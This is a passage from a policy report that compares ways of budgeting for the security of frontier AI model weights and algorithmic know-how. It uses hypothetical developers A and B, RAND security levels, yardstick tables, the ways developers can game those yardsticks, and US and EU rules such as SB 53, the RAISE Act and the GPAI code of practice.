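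Brundage is more optimistic about protecting weights. Few people need to handle them directly, so a developer can put them in the equivalent of a deep vault and let only certain kinds of data through. He imagines a data centre where several people must approve any transfer of weights and others closely watch anyone who goes near the chips.

He also points out that companies already routinely protect some very valuable files that are in use all day, such as the secret keys that let browsers recognise genuine websites. Those keys would be worth billions to a thief. This is encouraging, but a key is tiny and can stay inside one sealed device, while a large model has to run across many chips at once. Brundage noted in early 2025 that sealed-chip technology could not yet handle full-size models and needed far more testing.

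RAND and Brundage can both be right, because RAND was describing what was possible in 2024 and Brundage was describing what developers could achieve with shared research and government support. Brundage's argument gives a developer good reason to begin the work, but it doesn't show that anyone will reach SL5 by 2028. A board should therefore treat the $1.1 billion as the cost of a serious attempt to reach SL5.

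### Preparing now and switching on later

Nevo and the task force both propose that developers prepare for SL5 without adopting it immediately. Developers would build the facilities, order the chips and vet the staff, then wait until a model is dangerous enough to justify the inconvenience. The task force wants developers to be able to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to.

A developer saves money by waiting to use the defences until it needs them, because most of the cost to research begins only when they are in use. Suppose it pays the $240 million a year for buildings, hardware and software, plus $130 million, half of the $260 million in other yearly costs, to keep a core team ready. Being prepared then costs $370 million a year. This saves A $730 million for each year it doesn't need SL5, and saves B $280 million.

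If A tested a finished model, found it dangerous and only then began to switch on SL5, it would finish six months later, at about the time public models caught up. The weights would have had weaker protection for nearly the whole time they were worth stealing. A therefore has to decide before training starts, based on what it expects the next model to do.

Nevo's pilot sites could cover part of the gap by housing a model that turned out to be dangerous after training, but a site would have to be ready and empty when the developer needed it. An auditor should also ask for a rehearsal, because a company could otherwise claim for years that it could reach SL5 in six months without having tried.

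### Know-how is a second asset

Defences designed for large files give much less protection to technical know-how. A data cap of 5.5 gigabytes a day would stop a thief from copying a 2-terabyte model quickly, but a 10-kilobyte description of a training method would get through in a fraction of a second. According to Thiergart, an engineer left Google in 2024 with more than 500 documents about chip design.

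*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), works out what it would take to protect algorithmic insights. It defines these as methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a model's layout or ways of running it faster. A developer can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are also in code, documents, messages and people's heads.

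Algorithmic secrets can be worth more than any single model, because a thief can reuse them in later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on the pace of algorithmic improvement that roughly matches Aschenbrenner's figure of a threefold gain a year.

The RAND team defined five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker. A developer has to secure its weights and then add further measures, the most important of which is dividing knowledge into compartments so that few people know a complete method. At the second level, this means telling only the teams that need to know. The third level adds formal labels, access lists and monitoring for disloyal staff. At the fifth, nobody can work on protected insights from home or belong to more than one of the most secret compartments, and staff may have to live on site.

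The report gives no prices. Its evidence comes from 20 experts, most of them in security and only one in AI research. They were therefore better placed to judge how thieves would get in than how much the restrictions would slow research. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels. At the higher levels, specialists in ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether measures such as soundproofing were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly thought them essential.

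The cost depends heavily on how many people the restrictions affect. If strict compartments take up 10% of an engineer's working time, applying them to all 2,000 of A's engineers would waste $120 million a year in pay. Applying them only to the 100 who know its most valuable methods would waste $6 million a year, but this works only if A can tell which methods those are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that guarding a few methods is enough, because some of the most important ideas are also the simplest and easiest to pass on.

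A developer may reasonably protect its weights and its insights at different levels. In the RAND team's example, a company protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second because it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. The company's board needs a separate budget for each asset, since A could spend $1.1 billion on protecting its weights and still leave its insights open to a professional criminal gang.

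## Compare the results, choose a yardstick and check that it is met

Developer A's board would budget $55 million a year for security if it copied the average share of IT spending and left out compute, but $7.8 billion if it counted the harm to the whole country and assumed that protection is expensive. The board needs to know why these figures differ so much and which to base its budget on.

### The results side by side

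The first four rows of the table use surveys and Anthropic's 2025 staffing range. The next four use the Gordon–Loeb model with a 30% yearly chance of theft, and the last two use a priced list of defences against a chosen attacker.

| Yardstick | Developer A, $ million a year | Developer B, $ million a year | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% of revenue | 150 | 0.75 | 200 |
| 10.9% of IT spending, compute left out | 55 | 5.5 | 10 |
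| 10.9% of IT spending, compute counted | 1,363 | 332 | 4.1 |
| 5% of staff (pay only) | 150 | 12 | 12.5 |
| Private loss, α = 0.02 | 337 | 162 | 2.1 |
| Private loss, α = 0.0002 | 0 | 0 | – |
| With $100 billion external loss, α = 0.02 | 1,230 | 1,190 | 1.03 |
| With $100 billion external loss, α = 0.0002 | 7,800 | 7,400 | 1.06 |
| Defences for SL4 | 610 | 340 | 1.8 |
| Defences for SL5 | 1,100 | 650 | 1.7 |

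Leaving out the zeros, A's highest target is about 140 times its lowest, and B's is nearly 10,000 times its lowest. The targets vary this much because the rows measure different things, which also makes an average of all ten meaningless. A survey average is what other companies pay. The private-loss target is what it makes sense for shareholders to pay, and the target with external losses is what a country would want them to pay. The last two rows are what it would cost to stop a particular thief.

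Only the targets that include external losses are almost the same for both developers. The SL4 and SL5 budgets are fairly close, differing only because A has more compute to lose, and would buy both developers the same protection. The revenue share is the worst yardstick by this test, and the staff share is the second worst.

Whether A passes also depends on the choice of row. Its security spending, including lost compute, is $570 million. That is well above the private-loss target for α = 0.02 but only about half the cost of SL5.

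### The inputs that move the answer most

| Input | Change | Effect on A's target |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of IT spending | Count compute instead of leaving it out | 25 times higher |
| Survey used for the revenue share | 0.57% to 7.6% | 13 times higher |
| α, with a $100 billion external loss | 0.02 to 0.0002 | 6 times higher |
| External loss, if α = 0.02 | $4.5 billion to $500 billion | 6.5 times higher |
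| External loss, if α = 0.0002 | $4.5 billion to $500 billion | From zero to $22.7 billion |
| Attacker to stop | OC4 to OC5 | 1.8 times higher |
| Compute lost at SL5 | 5% to 10% | 1.5 times higher |

The definition of IT spending changes A's target by more than $1.3 billion, although a new definition tells nobody anything about thieves or defences.

The uncertainty about α and the external loss is harder to remove. Hired attackers can help narrow the range for α, but the external loss will remain a matter of judgement.

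The budgets for SL4 and SL5 look the most stable, but partly because they use invented prices. The real costs could be twice as high. However, a developer can get real quotations for most of the defences, but not for the harm from a stolen model.

### Scores on the five tests

| Yardstick | Rises with the risk | Measurable | Outsiders can check it | Hard to game | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
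| Share of revenue | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Share of IT or compute spending | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Good |
| Value of the asset, with external loss | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Cost to the attacker | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |

Compute spending gets only a fair score for tracking the risk because it doesn't reflect better training methods. Asset value is hard to measure because two competent analysts could choose values of α that differ a hundredfold. An outsider can examine their reasoning but can't show which is right.

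Cost to the attacker gets only a fair score for measurability because failed tests prove little and no test deals well with insiders. It gets a good score for early warning on the assumption that the board chooses the attacker before training begins.

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because the revenue share would gain points for convenience even though it fails the most important test. A board can't rely on cost to the attacker alone either, because that doesn't show whether stopping a particular attacker is worth the money.

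### Combine them in order

The board starts by listing the developer's models, including those it doesn't sell. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends an inventory of all internal models, because some never go through a safety evaluation. These include versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing, and versions that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. A version without safeguards may be more useful to a thief than the product, and a security plan that covers only products would leave it out.

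For each model, the board asks whether stealing it would give a hostile state much that it could not download for free. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), similarly exempts a model from its security commitment if a downloadable model is more capable.

Next, the board names the strongest attacker the developer must be able to stop, and by what date. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes OC4, a standard operation by a leading state agency, as the minimum for internal models that are riskier than the developer's best public one. If the model may soon automate AI research, the board should consider OC5. The choice of attacker determines which defences the developer needs, and therefore its security budget.

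The board then uses the value of the asset to test whether the defences are worth their cost. It divides the yearly cost of the defences by the loss from a theft. The result is the smallest reduction in the yearly chance of theft that would justify the cost.

| Reduction that would pay for SL5, percentage points | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Private loss only | 11 | 22 |
| With $4.5 billion external loss | 7.6 | 8.7 |
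| With $100 billion external loss | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The board doesn't need an exact α. If the chance of theft starts at 30%, SL5 would have to remove nearly three-quarters of it to pay off for B's shareholders alone, but only a fiftieth if the board also counts a $100 billion external loss. If strict controls also cost A $720 million a year in extra research compute, the required reduction rises from 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points, which is still small. A board that can't justify even a modest estimate of the external loss should choose a weaker attacker to defend against.

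Finally, the board compares the developer's spending with the input ratios. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, as is a security team that stays the same size while compute doubles, but a high ratio is not evidence of safety.

Suppose A chooses OC4. It spends $570 million of the about $610 million it needs, but if its engineers have never isolated the weights from the office network, it may still be at SL3. In that case, an extra $40 million won't change its level unless it pays for the missing controls. Suppose B spends $20 million a year. That is 27 times its revenue norm but only 6% of what it needs for SL4.

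The board should repeat the procedure before every large training run and after any serious intrusion.

### When the developer can't afford it

SL4 would cost B 3.4 times its revenue but only about 11% of what it spends on compute. So when a developer says it can't afford security, the first question is whether it could buy fewer chips.

Public help can reduce some of the costs. Mitch and colleagues note that American government teams already test defence contractors' systems for free. Small contractors can also get free advice and training when the government can't relax its requirements. Similar help would give B expertise, but it would cover little of SL4's $250 million in direct costs. A larger subsidy should come with conditions, such as regular inspections and a limit on what B may train before its defences are ready.

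Delaying the model makes sense if B lacks something that takes time to get, such as vetted staff or suitable chips. Delaying it to save money is expensive, because B's compute costs $250 million a month. Leaving it idle for half a year would waste $1.5 billion, enough to pay for more than four years of SL4. B could reduce the waste by using the chips to serve customers or train less dangerous models.

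B could also hold weaker weights, either by training a model no more capable than the free ones or by deleting dangerous internal versions it no longer needs. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, the duty to protect a model's weights ends when the developer publishes or securely deletes them. Publishing would be a bad solution for a dangerous model, but a separate commitment in the code requires developers to restrict or withhold a model if its risks are unacceptable.

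The same commitment applies to development. A developer that finds the risks unacceptable must add protection and reassess the risks before it proceeds. B should follow this rule no matter how small its revenue is.

### The case for a simple spending floor

Judging whether defences would stop a state takes a long time. Much of the evidence is secret, and the developer may dispute the result, as Anthropic disputed its reported rating. Regulators can also fall behind. Mitch and colleagues report that delays in the American programme that approves cloud services led some agencies to use unapproved ones. The government had not updated the cybersecurity guidance in its programme for chemical plants for more than a decade.

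A spending floor avoids these delays. Suppose a regulator requires every developer whose weights are better than those freely available to spend at least $100 million a year, plus 0.5% of its compute spending, directly on security. A's floor is $160 million, so it passes with its $210 million, while B's is $115 million, so it fails with its $20 million. The regulator could learn this from the accounts in an afternoon, long before hired attackers finished their work.

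The fixed part makes the floor similar for both developers. The $100 million is illustrative and equals a fifth of the direct cost of SL5 in the invented budget. A real regulator should calculate this figure from the cost of a minimum team and the basic controls.

One objection to a floor is that boards might stop there, just as companies in Kanai and Matsuura's simulations settled for the minimum rating. This is hard to prevent, but the regulator can at least refuse to treat meeting the floor as proof of adequate security. A floor could also force an efficient developer to waste money, so the regulator can exempt a developer whose defences have withstood a serious government test. On balance a floor seems worthwhile, because it quickly catches a developer like B that has hardly begun.

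### Which yardstick suits whom

A board should choose which attacker to defend against and budget for the defences. It can see the whole security plan, question the engineers and delay a training run. It also has to consider losses to people outside the company, because shareholders' losses alone would justify far less protection.

Investors and insurers mostly care about the developer's own losses. An insurer that covers B's losses up to $500 million has no financial reason to demand protection against $100 billion of harm to others. It also has few past thefts on which to base a premium. An investor who can't see the security plan can start with security spending as a share of compute spending, then ask which attacker the developer has prepared for and who tested the defences. A developer that can't answer those questions is a bad risk, even if that share is high.

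A regulator should base the requirement on the attacker and use the external loss to justify it. It can use the floor to decide whom to inspect first. The revenue share is useful mainly for quickly comparing large companies, and a regulator should never use it to excuse a small one.

### How developers can game the yardsticks

A developer can inflate any input ratio by relabelling costs, so a regulator needs fixed rules on which costs count. The rules should also cover affiliates, because a developer can move revenue or compute contracts into them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) does this for revenue by adding affiliates' sales to the developer's own.

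If the yardstick is asset value, managers can justify a small budget by assuming a small loss and a low probability of theft. An auditor should ask for the same calculation with higher estimates of both. If the yardstick is cost to the attacker, the easiest way for managers to lower the bar is to name a weak attacker. A developer that promises to stop criminal gangs may do so and still have its weights stolen by a spy. The regulator should therefore decide the weakest attacker that developers of the most dangerous models must be able to stop.

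Developers can also pass a test by narrowing its scope. They may let testers examine the main data centre but not suppliers, staff or old copies of the weights. Mitch and colleagues cite research on a related problem in the payment card industry, where some of the automated scanners used for certification did not consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

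A company may also hire whichever evaluator is easiest to please. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. The proposal concerns assessments of dangerous models, but it would work equally well for security tests. Anthropic also wants developers to test their own defences and tell the government which kinds of weakness they found. Those reports would be useful, but developers would still control the scope of the tests, so a regulator also needs the right to order tests of its own.

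### Lessons from nuclear plants, chemical plants and hospitals

Mitch and colleagues found that companies often fail to meet security rules when nobody checks. In the early years of America's health privacy law, the government relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for patients' electronic records. Defence contractors could also vouch for their own security, but audits in 2019 found that some did not even require a second proof of identity at login. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work.

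An AI developer's statement that it has reached SL4 therefore deserves little weight on its own. The health regulator had an excuse for not visiting every organisation it oversees, since there are more than a million and at one point it had only 60 investigators. A regulator of leading AI developers would oversee few enough companies to visit them all.

The chemical programme offers a better way to decide whom to inspect. Its strict rules applied to sites that held more than a set quantity of dangerous chemicals, so they covered a small company with a large tank of poison gas. The equivalent for AI is to regulate B because of the weights it holds. Each site had to meet 18 security goals, such as deterring theft, but could choose its own methods, and inspectors then reviewed its plan. The freedom to choose methods suits AI developers too, because a company that owns its data centres needs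 different controls from one that rents them.

Such flexibility requires inspectors who can tell a good plan from a weak one. Precise rules are easier to enforce, but one security expert told the RAND team that companies may treat them as boxes to tick. The best approach for AI is probably a mixture, in which a regulator prescribes basic controls, such as a register of every copy of the weights, and sets a goal for the rest.

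Under nuclear regulation, plant operators also report performance figures and security events continuously, and inspectors concentrate on plants with repeated or serious problems. The regulator can suspend or revoke an operator's licence, and that threat is credible enough to make a company act even if the regulator seldom carries it out.

Fines alone may not have the same effect on a developer like B. Mitch and colleagues outline an American regime for AI in which fines for critical failures start at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5 million a day. They suggest capping the total at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%, which would be $400 million for A and $2 million for B. If fines were the only penalty, B would save money by paying $2 million instead of spending $340 million on SL4. The regime could also halt training, a penalty B would take seriously.

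These cases are better evidence about compliance than about security. Mitch and colleagues could not say which approach worked best, because there was too little public data on how well the regulated companies were protected. A hospital or card company that follows every rule may still be an easy target for a state. Inspectors should therefore check an AI developer's documents and equipment, and also have people with a state's skills try to break in.

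### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code don't set a ratio for security spending or require a developer to be able to stop an attack by a nation-state.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending ratio | None | None | None ("appropriate" resources) |
| Attackers to stop | "Internal or external parties" | "Internal or external parties" | The developer must name them |
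| Does the main security duty cover Developer B? | No | No | Yes, if B signs |
| When the developer must report a theft of weights | If it causes death or injury, within 15 days | If it causes death or injury, within 72 hours | Within 5 days |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. A developer that breaks its plan faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than A spends on security in a day. A vague plan is also safer for the company than a precise one, because it is harder to break.

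Only developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish such a plan, so B is exempt. B would still have to report serious incidents if its model exceeded the law's threshold for training compute, but only large developers can be fined. The law therefore has the same flaw as the revenue norm.

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, uses the same wording on weights and the same revenue threshold as California's law. The amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on compute, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. With $3 billion of compute a year, B would very probably have met the old definition. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes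 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Both states also define a reportable theft too narrowly. If a foreign agency copied A's weights and used them quietly, no one could trace a death or injury to the theft, so A might not have to report it.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). How useful these audits are will depend on the standard the auditors apply. If they only check whether a developer kept its own promises, a developer that promised little will pass.

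The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* comes closest to the procedure recommended here. A developer that signs it must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state and "other expected threat actors". The developer must explain to the EU's AI Office how its defences meet that goal, and may have to justify departures from a list of controls that includes encryption, background checks, frequent simulated attacks and tests of employees' integrity. The code also calls for regular outside reviews, but only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate, so a developer has some room to decide that it needs none.

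The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act's duties for the most powerful models depend on training compute rather than revenue, so they would apply to B if it offered its model in Europe.

The code's main weakness is that the developer chooses which attackers to defend against. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, drew on the code and SB 53 to write an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It sets SL3 as the goal for a model that succeeds half the time at hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. METR stresses that the example doesn't represent its recommendations and that it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to an acceptable level. A company that adopted it would name the attackers it defends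 against, as the code requires, but leave out the states most likely to want its weights.

Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would close two of the gaps in the state laws. Developers would have to report any theft of weights, whether or not it injured anyone. The rules would cover companies that train large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. B spends $2.85 billion a year on research compute alone, so it would be covered despite its tiny revenue. The proposal would require security "scaled to the consequences of compromise", which is the right principle, but it doesn't specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop.
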